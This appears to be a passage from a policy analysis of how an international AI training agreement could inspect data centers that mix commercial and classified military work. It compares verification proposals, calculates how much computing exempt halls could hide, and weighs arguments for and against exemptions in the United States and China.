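*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in the national-security magazine War on the Rocks, describes a milder agreement that would not limit training. The United States and China would each declare training runs above an agreed size, which Daley does not specify, before starting them. A joint secretariat would check companies' tamper-evident records against chip inventories and request managed access if the evidence suggested a violation. Daley recognizes that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs,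 but the proposal has no exemption clause and no separate procedure for military work.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses an Uppsala University database that covers 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, countries inspected each other 95% of the time. In multilateral treaties, an international institution supplied the inspectors in about 47% of cases. For AI, the paper recommends a new inspectorate that would rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring, with routine visits to the largest sites and visits to others when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another.

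These proposals do not mention training thresholds or military sites. A classified hall would complicate their automatic trigger because it would presumably send no data to the monitoring network. The network would have to classify the missing data as either suspicious or normal.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 of the IAEA's methods. One of them, an itemized list of the nuclear material at a plant, could become a confidential inventory of a data center's chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates this hard to achieve for now because it needs a central body with the power to demand the inventory. The discussion sets no training threshold and no rule for military sites.

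| Proposal | Training threshold | What to declare | Inspectors | Government and military computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10^24 operations; approval needed above 10^22 | Clusters above 16 H100s or the equivalent | American and Chinese inspectors, with a new technical body | Covered, with less foreign access at sensitive sites |
| Baker and colleagues | Not fixed; thousands of chips for months | Large clusters and their uses | Left open | No exemption |
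| Harack and colleagues | No single limit | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | May have to be covered, with secrets protected |
| Daley | Left to negotiators | Large training runs, before they start | Joint secretariat | Recognized, but no special clause |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Silent | No detailed list | New international inspectorate | Silent |
| Krawec | Silent | Hardware in each data center | Central body still to be created | Silent |

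A proposal that does not address military computing should not be read as either covering or exempting it. Negotiators would have to write a rule.

### What outsiders can see without entering

The location and size of a publicly announced campus are not secret. Before construction began at Portsmouth, anyone could find out who would own and use the data center, who would supply the chips, how many buildings were possible and which power lines would serve them. Scher and colleagues expect data centers with more than 100,000 H100s to be hard to hide. Portsmouth would have the equivalent of about 10 million H100s if its accelerators were two and a half times as fast as an H100.

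*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey of ten ways to check an AI agreement, identifies five that a country could use without another's permission. The country could take visible and infrared pictures from satellites, estimate electricity use, study customs records, follow large payments, and encourage insiders to report violations. At Portsmouth, satellite pictures would show new buildings, transformers and cooling equipment, and infrared images could indicate which buildings were running.

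If outsiders estimated the number of accelerators from the power supply, even a small percentage error could hide many of them. An error of 2% on 8 gigawatts is 160 megawatts, nearly as much power as the Solstice supercomputer needs. Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse energy measurements may reveal only large violations.

Outside observers would find it much harder to learn what the machines were computing. Baker and colleagues think patterns in power use can help distinguish training from inference, but they consider the method too coarse to verify detailed rules, and their proposed measurements come from equipment inside the data center. A classified hall would also look much like a commercial one from above. If it used 80 megawatts, it would take up about a sixth of an average Portsmouth building and give off the same kind of heat as the halls around it.

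Private researchers, as well as governments, can access much of this evidence. Krawec proposes a public database modeled on the IAEA's collection of news reports, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts. It is the most feasible of the three tools Krawec discusses in detail, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. It would be useful to add Pike County's records of payments for each operating building.

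A treaty could protect outside monitoring by forbidding countries to interfere with satellites or hide things from them. All ten non-interference clauses that Andersson Sundén and colleagues found were in bilateral treaties. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement includes such a clause and a ban on deliberate concealment, and neither provision has an exception for military bases.

Governments may become less comfortable with outside monitoring as analysis improves. Daley points out that someone could combine satellite images with data on power use, hiring, publications and chip deliveries to work out when a laboratory was developing a new model. A rival could also store today's data and analyze it later with better AI.

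### Inspecting a campus with one classified hall

A hypothetical hybrid campus has 8 gigawatts of IT capacity, the size planned for Portsmouth. A contractor runs one 80-megawatt hall for classified government work, and commercial users occupy the rest. No agency has reserved such a hall at Portsmouth, but the Army plans a classified side at Fort Bliss. An inspection of the campus could have five parts, beginning with a declaration of the whole site.

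The government's declaration would include the classified hall and provide a plan of the buildings, the power supply to each hall, the number of accelerators, and the names of the owners and operators. Under the MIRI draft, the government would submit this declaration within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors would know the size and location of the hall they could not fully examine, but not what it was computing or whether the government had failed to declare another site.

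Owners and users could file separate reports, as Baker and colleagues suggest. At Portsmouth, SB Energy could report the buildings and power, and OpenAI could report what it had computed. Inspectors could then ask about any mismatch between the two reports. The government agency would have to report its own hall or authorize its contractor to do so.

Inspectors could check the building plans most thoroughly during construction. The IAEA visits nuclear plants at that stage to look for undeclared rooms and pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest similar visits to data centers. Inspectors might be able to see the classified hall empty only before it opened, so they could walk through it then, trace its cables and agree with the government on its exact boundary.

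Even the number of accelerators in the classified hall could be sensitive. Daley notes that information about chips and their use can reveal how quickly a country could mobilize its computing. The government might therefore declare a maximum and keep the exact number secret.

Next, inspectors would count the accelerators and compare their serial numbers with the register. At Portsmouth, Nvidia's delivery records would provide an independent check. A full count of about 4 million accelerators would be slow, but a random sample could reveal widespread errors. If 1% of the entries were false, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling from the register would miss unlisted accelerators, so inspectors would also have to choose racks at random and check everything inside.

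Inspectors could not freely examine accelerators in the classified hall. They could instead record each one on delivery, before it handled classified data, and follow it to the hall's entrance. The MIRI draft would count a broken accelerator as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, so the agency could not write off old accelerators and move them elsewhere. These checks would show the maximum number of accelerators in the hall, and therefore its maximum computing capacity, but not how the agency used them.

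Inspectors would also put meters on the hall's power supply to see whether the hall had expanded beyond its declared limit and to help check how many accelerators were in use. They would need to look for unmetered cables and backup generators, which could add power without appearing in the readings.

The power reading is a poor measure of how much arithmetic the accelerators have done. Baker and colleagues report that an accelerator may use less than 1% or as much as about 90% of its rated speed, depending on the task and the software. Over 90 days, 40,000 accelerators, each rated at 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 8 × 10^24 operations at 1% of their rated speed and 7 × 10^26 at 90%. Accelerators generally use less power when they do less arithmetic, so the reading would narrow this range, but the relationship is complicated.

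In the commercial halls, inspectors could compare the power readings with the jobs the company had declared. They could estimate how many accelerator-hours those jobs needed and check whether the pattern of power use matched. The agency would not declare its jobs in the classified hall, so inspectors could use the meter there only to estimate the most computing that could have been done.

Network monitors at the hall's boundary would show whether its accelerators were working together with those outside. With current methods, accelerators exchange far more data when training a model together than when running inference. If no cable crossed the boundary, inspectors could rule out joint training with outside accelerators over a wired network, but they would still know nothing about traffic between the accelerators inside.

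A slow connection would hinder joint training, but the agency could still copy a finished model into the hall. Scher and colleagues treat separate machines as one cluster if the connection between them is faster than 25 gigabits a second. At that speed, a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take just over five minutes to transfer. The agency could then continue training a model that a company had developed next door. An agreement would therefore need rules on which models were allowed in the hall, and boundary monitors alone could not enforce them, because someone could carry in a copy on a drive.

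Inspectors would fully inspect the commercial halls. The operators would provide their job records, code and models. Inspectors would choose parts of a declared training run at random, repeat them on computers they trusted and check whether they got similar results. They could also record samples of the data passing between machines and interview staff privately. Baker and colleagues think several of these methods could provide largely independent checks, but much of the equipment needs further development. They expect a capable government could defeat the security features in today's AI chips. Interviews and whistleblower protections could start sooner, although their reliability is uncertain.

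OpenAI would find some versions of this inspection very intrusive. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and give written approval for any training run above 10^22 operations. The company would have to show the technical body all its training code and data. Inspectors could not take storage devices or data away, but they could remember what they had seen.

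Harack and colleagues describe a less revealing method. As a job ran, equipment in the data center would calculate a short string of characters from the job's data and code. The string would uniquely identify what had run without revealing it. Later, the company would load the original data and code into a neutral data center that both governments had helped build and secure. A program there would confirm that they matched the string and test whether the job had followed the rules, and only the answer would leave the building. One version would use security features already on some AI chips, while the other would need new network equipment. No such neutral data center exists yet.

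Even a full inspection would have a margin of error. According to Baker and colleagues, devices that measure accelerators from outside work best when governments can tolerate a small share of the computing going undeclared. On this campus, 1% of the commercial computing would almost equal the classified hall's entire capacity. Inspectors would need more precise measurements here than at a small data center to detect a secret training run of the same size.

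Some commercial users might also handle classified data or work for the government. Baker and colleagues suggest that large customers could keep their own records and give them to inspectors on request. This would protect a military customer's data from the data center operator, but the customer would still have to show inspectors enough to explain how it used the machines.

The last part would be managed access at the classified hall's boundary. Inspectors could walk around the hall and check its seals, meters, cables and cooling pipes against the agreed plan. If the readings did not make sense, the host might offer a short escorted visit with the equipment covered, or open a few racks the inspectors picked at random. These measures could show that the hall had not expanded or been connected to neighboring halls, but not whether it had been used to train a frontier model.

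Negotiators could narrow that gap by limiting the speed of the links between accelerators inside the hall. This would keep inference practical but make large-scale training very slow. The MIRI draft allows restrictions like this. The limit might suit a hall that ran finished models for targeting or logistics, but it would suit weapons simulations poorly because they often need fast links too. Baker and colleagues suggest that owners could move some non-AI work to ordinary processors or develop separate tests for it. NNSA would probably refuse to redesign the Mission supercomputer to make inspection easier.

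The neutral data center could in principle check classified jobs as well as commercial ones, but the Defense Department would have to trust that China could not extract anything from a building that China had helped design. Employees of the classified hall could report violations, but American law punishes unauthorized disclosure of classified information. Scher and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers from prosecution and canceling secrecy agreements that prevent them from reporting. Congress would probably have to change the law before many employees would risk reporting violations.

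If neither side accepted these measures, the argument over access could become circular. Daley expects governments that fear spying to restrict what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement can then use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying. As a partial remedy, Daley proposes monitoring equipment that separates evidence about the treaty from other secrets and lets the host check what the equipment has recorded. Nobody has shown that this would work against a determined government.

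### How much computing a 1% exemption could hide

A 1% exemption for a campus with 8 gigawatts of IT capacity would cover 80 megawatts, the size of the classified hall. The hall could run 40,000 accelerators at 2 kilowatts each.

The amount of computing they could do is the number of accelerators, multiplied by their rated speed, the share of that speed they actually use, and the time in seconds. The accelerators in Oak Ridge's Lux supercomputer can each perform about 5 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. Modern accelerators are typically about half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives 2.5 × 10^15. At 40% of that speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the calculation is:

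40,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

The result does not depend heavily on the choice of chip. If each accelerator drew 1.8 kilowatts, the hall could hold about 44,000, and the total would rise to 3.5 × 10^26. With 8-bit arithmetic, the original 40,000 could perform about 6.2 × 10^26. Even a hall full of H100s, at an assumed 1.4 kilowatts each, could perform about 1.8 × 10^26.

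The table compares the 16-bit result with several thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Act places extra duties on the developer of such a model but does not prohibit the training.

| Threshold | Operations | Time for the hall to reach it | Hall's 90-day total compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
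| Approval needed, MIRI draft | 10^22 | About 4 minutes | 31,000 times |
| Ban on further training of existing models, MIRI draft | 10^23 | About 42 minutes | 3,100 times |
| Ban on training, MIRI draft | 10^24 | About 7 hours | 310 times |
| Presumption of systemic risk, EU AI Act | 10^25 | About 3 days | 31 times |
| Reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 order | 10^26 | About 29 days | 3 times |

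These thresholds apply to individual models or training runs, while the calculation covers all the computing the hall could do in 90 days. The agency might use all of that computing for drone simulations and train no models, but inspectors outside the hall could not rule out a training run far above the limit.

The problem comes from defining the exemption as a percentage. At the 200-megawatt Solstice supercomputer, 1% would be 2 megawatts, enough for 1,000 accelerators. These could perform about 8 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, which is below the EU's threshold but eight times the MIRI limit. The same percentage at Portsmouth would allow forty times as much computing.

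An exempt hall could have only about 130 accelerators if it had to stay below 10^24 operations in 90 days, at the same speed and 40% use. They would draw around 260 kilowatts, or 0.003% of the power planned for the campus. A limit of 10^25 would allow about 1,300 accelerators, and 10^26 about 13,000. Inspectors who could see only the meter might have to assume 90% use, which would cut these accelerator counts by more than half.

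A fixed limit in megawatts would also become looser over time, because the agency could replace its accelerators with faster ones. Negotiators could avoid this by limiting the hall's total rated speed, in units such as the H100-equivalent in the MIRI draft. They would need a national limit as well as site limits. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across several data centers with little loss of efficiency, so a government could divide one training run among exempt halls on different campuses.

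A very small exemption might not satisfy the military. If the Army took all its rent at Fort Bliss in computing, it might get the use of about 800 accelerators. At the same speed, they could perform about 6 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, six times the MIRI limit but below the EU's threshold. An agreement could exempt the work of a hall that size from inspection if its limit were 10^26, but not if its limit were 10^24.

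## Would these sites be exempt? The arguments

No government has yet written an exemption for AI inspections, so people can only argue about what one would or should cover. Four arguments lead to different answers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains much of the argument for keeping the sites open to inspectors. The other three are reconstructed from treaties, leases and official policy, and no particular author has defended them in this form.

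### The sites would be shielded

1. States keep the right to exclude places that matter to their security.
2. A data center on a military base or a nuclear-weapons site is such a place.
3. The host state decides which places qualify.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that exemptions for defense and national security recur across the jurisdictions in its sample. Governments often don't publish their rules for military AI, so outsiders can't tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist. But an exemption from domestic regulation is different from a right to turn away inspectors, and the Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members no general right to do that. Still, the United States insisted on a national security exclusion in its dealings with the IAEA, and Congress gave the President power to refuse chemical inspections, so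 the United States would very probably ask for something similar in an AI agreement.

It is less clear that a leased data center is a security site. The best evidence that Washington would call it one is how broadly the government now uses the term "national security". In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets AI policy for the "national security enterprise", including the military, the intelligence agencies, and any other agency that uses national-security systems or has a national-security role. The memorandum calls for a plan to build high-security AI computing facilities. It directs the Energy Department to develop national-security uses of AI through the Genesis Mission, which also includes a machine with paying customers. It offers willing companies help vetting staff and protecting their data centers.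 According to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), agencies must also protect the most advanced models and their data centers against foreign rivals.

The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, said in a January AI strategy that it plans to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars in private investment going into AI and to help set technical standards for "new secure datacenters". The strategy doesn't mention bases, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said the military will pursue computing power on its own installations, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. If the military comes to rely on commercial computing, officials could more easily describe a commercial data center as part of the country's defenses.

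However, most of this evidence has little to do with who owns the land. The memorandum offers protection to private data centers anywhere in the country. If that made a data center a security site, OpenAI's campuses on private land would qualify too, and the exemption would cover most American frontier training, leaving very little for an agreement to inspect. Some politicians already talk about data centers as a security matter. In These Times reported that Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, said in April that every state had an obligation to allow such data centers so that China would not win the technology race.

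The memorandum is also a weak legal basis for refusing a visit. It is about protecting AI from theft and interference. It creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government, so OpenAI could not use it to turn away inspectors whom the President had agreed to admit. But the President's officials would need only a plausible reason for an exemption, and they could find several in the memorandum. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may contain more.

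How much power the host has to decide depends on which treaty the negotiators copy. The IAEA cannot challenge a US decision to exclude a site, while other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can question how a host limits access. If the Defense Department made the decision about Fort Bliss, it would probably exclude much of the site. In its AI strategy, the department tells staff to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war". That instruction is meant to clear internal obstacles to new AI systems, not to guide treaty inspections, but officials used to working that way seem unlikely to allow inspectors much access.

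The argument is convincing for the Mission supercomputer and for a classified hall at Fort Bliss, but weak for OpenAI's halls at Portsmouth. There, officials would have to rely on who owns the land, what is nearby, or a very broad idea of national security.

Some checks might still be possible at a site closed to visitors. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses secure devices that would accompany AI chips and verify claims about the chips' work, such as how much computing a training run used. Governments could install them in military data centers, where they might matter more than in commercial ones. The data center could be cut off from outside networks and release only a minimal statement of compliance. The devices would provide no information about data centers that did not have them.

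### The sites would have to be open

1. A limit on training means little if the largest clusters are outside it.
2. Some of the largest clusters will be on federal land.
3. A rival would claim any exemption that the United States claimed.

Inspection proposals generally start with the largest clusters. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes limiting inspections to those clusters and protecting trade secrets. The draft by Scher and colleagues also covers far smaller clusters. They reject voluntary declarations because each country would assume the other was hiding chips.

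A critic could answer that an exempt cluster need not undermine the limit if its owner makes the connections between groups of chips too slow for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates how slow they would have to be, using Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, and groups of 128 H100 chips. In ordinary training, each group has to share an adjustment for every parameter after each batch of data. At two bytes per parameter, that is about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. A group that is only answering users' questions receives about 85 kilobytes of text a second.

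Newer methods might cut training traffic ten-thousandfold, to about 13 megabytes a second. Even then, a limit of 125 kilobytes a second between groups would make training roughly a hundred times slower, while leaving enough bandwidth for the text. Loading the model at that speed would take 75 days, so the operator would need a fast connection every couple of days.

Even in a military hall that only ran finished models, this method would have three weaknesses. Inspectors would need cameras on the network switches and occasional visits, so the hall would not be fully exempt. A single group of 128 newer accelerators could also perform about 10^24 operations, the MIRI draft's limit for a training run, in 90 days without any outside connection. The limit would also become less effective over time. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen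 by about two thirds each year. If that continued for three years, an exempt hall could train a model that would have taken about 27 times as much computing when the agreement was signed.

The claim about federal land depends on planned construction. Portsmouth has no data center yet, and its first 800 megawatts would be smaller than Colossus 2. An exemption can still matter without covering the world's largest campus. In the example of a 1% exemption, an 80-megawatt hall could exceed every training threshold under discussion in a month or less.

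### What China could exempt

China already has computing centers where civilian and military users appear to share a site. The best-documented is the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, opened in 2009, which serves more than 6,000 clients, including science and defense agencies, according to Yee in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers*. In February 2026 an anonymous account offered to sell data that it said came from the center and was linked to both the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China, which makes airliners, and the National University of Defense Technology. Samples included documents marked "secret" and renderings of bombs and missiles. CNN could not verify where the data came from, but several experts thought the samples looked genuine.

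The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) had already put the Tianjin supercomputing center on the US Commerce Department's export blacklist, along with centers in Changsha and Guangzhou. The bureau believed that the Tianhe supercomputers at the three centers were being used in "nuclear explosive activities". It gave an address at Sun Yat-sen University for the Guangzhou center. The department added four more national centers in *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021). These are accusations by a rival government, which published little of its evidence.

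One of the four, in Jinan, is also affiliated with a university. In June 2026 the center bought Nvidia graphics cards and desktop AI computers through a Chinese supplier, according to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026). The purchase was worth only about $22,000, but it suggests that Nvidia's delivery records, which are a good check on the number of accelerators at Portsmouth, would be less reliable in China.

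The older Chinese centers are not frontier training sites, so the parallel is imperfect. The Sugon 8000, a Chinese system designed for more than 100,000 accelerators, is a closer match in size, with about as many as Solstice. Wang and Ma (2026) report in *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* that it can run both high-precision scientific calculations and AI training, and that Sugon plans to offer it to universities, companies and individuals. They mention no military users, but Sugon has publicly acknowledged military uses of its earlier high-performance computers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019).

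If the United States exempted a whole building because of one military customer, China could exempt the Tianjin center for the same reason. American officials would have difficulty objecting, because they blacklisted the entire center, including its civilian users, over its suspected weapons work. The blacklisting would also make it hard for them to ask China to treat the Fort Bliss data center as commercial on the grounds that most of its customers were commercial.

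An exemption based on ownership would also work differently in the United States and China. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 contract notices for AI-related goods and services that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Nearly three quarters of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership. Some may have undisclosed state ties, and the notices exclude classified contracts. Still, China would probably want an exemption that covered military work at private companies. The United States might want the same for the computing it buys from Carlyle or OpenAI.

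The sites might still be closed to inspectors, because both governments might prefer to keep their own secrets and accept a weak agreement, or none. If the argument is right, they would have to give up some of that secrecy to get a limit on training that each could trust. Scher and colleagues concede that neither country was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to halt AI development.

### An exemption would attract frontier training

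1. Some developers would rather train where inspectors cannot go.
2. Exempt land would have enough power and space for them.
3. Moving there would cost them less than accepting inspections.

Developers have a reason to avoid inspectors, who might see their code, data and methods. But a training limit would still bind the United States on land exempt from inspection, and a company that exceeded it there would need the government's help or inattention. Other countries could not check whether the government was helping, however, and they might suspect it even if every developer complied.

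Little computing will be exempt in the next few years. The first 100 megawatts at Fort Bliss are due in fiscal year 2027, and Portsmouth, Dugway and Paducah come later. If an agreement took effect in 2028, most frontier training would be happening elsewhere. But even 100 megawatts of accelerators could perform nearly 4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so a developer could move one important training run to Fort Bliss and leave the rest of its work where it was.

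Inspections may also come much later than 2028. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* treats data center inspections as a long-term goal and notes that the IAEA approved its model inspection agreement thirteen years after its founding. If an AI agency founded in 2026 took as long, it would reach that stage in 2039, by which time all the leased campuses should be complete. Developers would have had plenty of time to choose their sites with an exemption in mind.

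Siting costs alone would probably not stop developers from choosing exempt sites. SB Energy and AEP Ohio plan to spend $4.2 billion on transmission at Portsmouth, or roughly $0.5 billion per gigawatt. The Paducah project is expected to cost more than $55 billion per gigawatt, including power plants and probably computers. If those figures are typical, new power lines add about 1% to the cost of a campus. Delay could be more expensive. At $2 per accelerator-hour, a developer that waited a year for an exempt hall with 40,000 accelerators would forgo about $700 million in revenue.

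An exemption's effect on commercial customers would depend on its wording. If it covered the land, a tenant could train in secret and sell its product as usual, since customers use a chatbot over a network and don't care where it is housed. If it covered only military work, the company would have to do some to qualify, and would then face restrictions. The White House memorandum bars companies from being able to disable an AI system that the military depends on, or from changing it materially without the government's approval. A developer that updates its models every few weeks might not want those conditions on its main training site.

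There are no AI inspections yet, so no company can have leased federal land to avoid them. Companies leased it mainly for power, space and quick permits. Exempting every data center on federal land would give them another reason to lease it. Exempting only specific classified halls would add much less incentive, because a company couldn't get the exemption just by signing a lease.

### Federal land would make inspection easier

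1. The government controls the gate and the lease.
2. It can use that control to admit inspectors and make the tenant cooperate.
3. It would want to.

The government could make consent to inspection a condition of the lease, whereas on private land it may need a warrant. The published solicitations contain no such condition, but the government could still add one to leases it has not signed.

The government also has power over private land. Scher and colleagues suggest it could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes in return for compensation, to gather AI chips at monitored sites. That would be slower and more expensive than enforcing a lease.

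Control of the gate can also make inspection harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that inspecting an AI data center in person may be much harder if it is part of a military installation, because inspectors are more likely to see unrelated secrets. It proposes that countries agree not to build data centers next to sensitive military facilities. The Air Force could get part of the benefit by moving its fences, which it told bidders it would try to do. The argument is therefore stronger for Portsmouth, or for a parcel at the edge of a base, than for a data center deep inside one.

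The most serious objection is that the US government would be both the landlord and the party under inspection, so it would be helping foreign inspectors check its own promises. If it wanted to hide a training run, it would have leverage over the tenant, which would depend on it for the lease and perhaps for military contracts too.

Defenders of the argument can reply that every arms inspection has this problem. The host controls entry to the country and usually to the site, yet the IAEA still verified the dilution of uranium at the US government's plant at Portsmouth. At an AI campus, inspectors could also compare the government's account with information from the tenant, Nvidia and the power company. Baker and colleagues add the suppliers of other specialized data center equipment, whose documents could help reveal undeclared sites.

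The reply is reasonable as long as these sources remain independent of the government. A private tenant with its own records and many commercial customers is harder to enlist in a deception than a laboratory contractor. Federal ownership makes an inspection easier to arrange only if the government is already willing to allow one.

### A building across the boundary

Portsmouth will have both federal and private land, and a building could stand on both. If a fifth of an average 470-megawatt building were on the federal side, that part would draw about 94 megawatts, more than the whole exempt hall in the 1% example. A single training run could use accelerators on both sides, and neither the software nor the electricity supply would be divided at the property line.

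If the exemption covered federal land, inspectors in a hall that crossed the boundary would have to stop at the line. They could measure the traffic crossing it and discover that machines on both sides were working on the same job, but they could see only part of that job. The government could also change the exempt area by buying or selling land, without moving any machines.

Negotiators could avoid most of this dispute by deciding access hall by hall. Each hall with its own power and network would be open to inspectors unless it was used for classified work. The government would lose little, because being on federal land doesn't make the work in a building secret.

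### A commercial hall requisitioned in a crisis

In a military crisis, the government might take over a commercial data hall that inspectors had been visiting for years. The argument for exempting it from inspection would then be strong, because the hall would be used for military work. But a rival would also have the most reason for alarm at that point. An average Portsmouth building could perform 10^26 operations in five days.

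The MIRI draft does not directly address requisition. It requires a country to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, but allows faster transfers in an emergency if the country reports them as soon as practicable. A requisition might not count as a transfer, though, because it changes who uses the chips without moving them.

An agreement could require notice of any change of user, a final count of the accelerators, and seals on the connections to neighboring halls. It could also protect the records made before the takeover. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an arrangement in which a party hands over a complete encrypted record and decrypts parts of it later. If the operator had deposited its records this way every day, the government could not alter them after taking over the hall, though inspectors would still learn little about how the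 hall was used afterward.

A time limit would give only modest protection, because the same building could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations in 30 days. But it would prevent a government from declaring a crisis once and keeping the building exempt for the rest of a 50-year lease.

### A model trained commercially and classified afterwards

OpenAI could train a model in an open hall at Portsmouth, under inspection, and then supply a copy for secret government work. This is likely to be routine, because the Department of War wants the latest models in use within 30 days of public release and leading models available to its staff at every level of classification.

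The original training should remain open to inspection because it was commercial at the time. The government might try to classify the training records later, especially if they revealed how the military's copy worked. This would hinder inspectors much less if they had already verified how much computing the training used and kept proof of it. Any exemption for secret information should therefore cover only facts that were already secret when the company had to declare them.

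Further training on the classified copy is harder to deal with, because in less than an hour the 80-megawatt hall in the 1% example could exceed the MIRI draft's limit on modifying existing models.

One possible safeguard is to keep a model's weights in the data center where the company trained it, or in a few other registered sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says this might be possible within one to five years, with very good security. But the military wants its own copies on classified networks. The two aims are compatible only if those networks run in registered halls where inspectors can at least confirm that large-scale training is impossible.

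### A machine that alternates between open and weapons work

A laboratory could use one supercomputer for open science one week and weapons simulations the next, as Sandia could with Red Storm. Exempting the whole machine would hide the open work too, but exempting only the classified periods would leave gaps in the records. In a gap of only about 28 hours, a machine the size of Solstice could perform 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic.

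Power readings would not establish what the machine had done in that time, because weapons simulations, like AI, use a lot of power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping AI and other computing in separate data centers, because other power-intensive work makes the readings hard to interpret.

A monitoring device that stayed with the accelerators during both kinds of work would be more useful, if engineers could build one that both countries trusted. It would not have to describe the simulations to confirm that no large training run had taken place. The laboratory would probably refuse to let inspectors take the device away afterwards, because it would have been next to classified data. Inspectors would have to examine it before the classified work began and rely on its seals after that.

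Until such a device exists, the simplest solution is to buy two machines. Los Alamos is already doing this with Mission and Vision, and inspectors could have full access to Vision while Mission stayed closed. A laboratory that could afford only one machine could instead accept a limit on its classified hours. But if the threshold were 10^25 operations, a machine as large as Solstice could do classified work for little more than a day before inspectors had to consider whether it had carried out a prohibited run.
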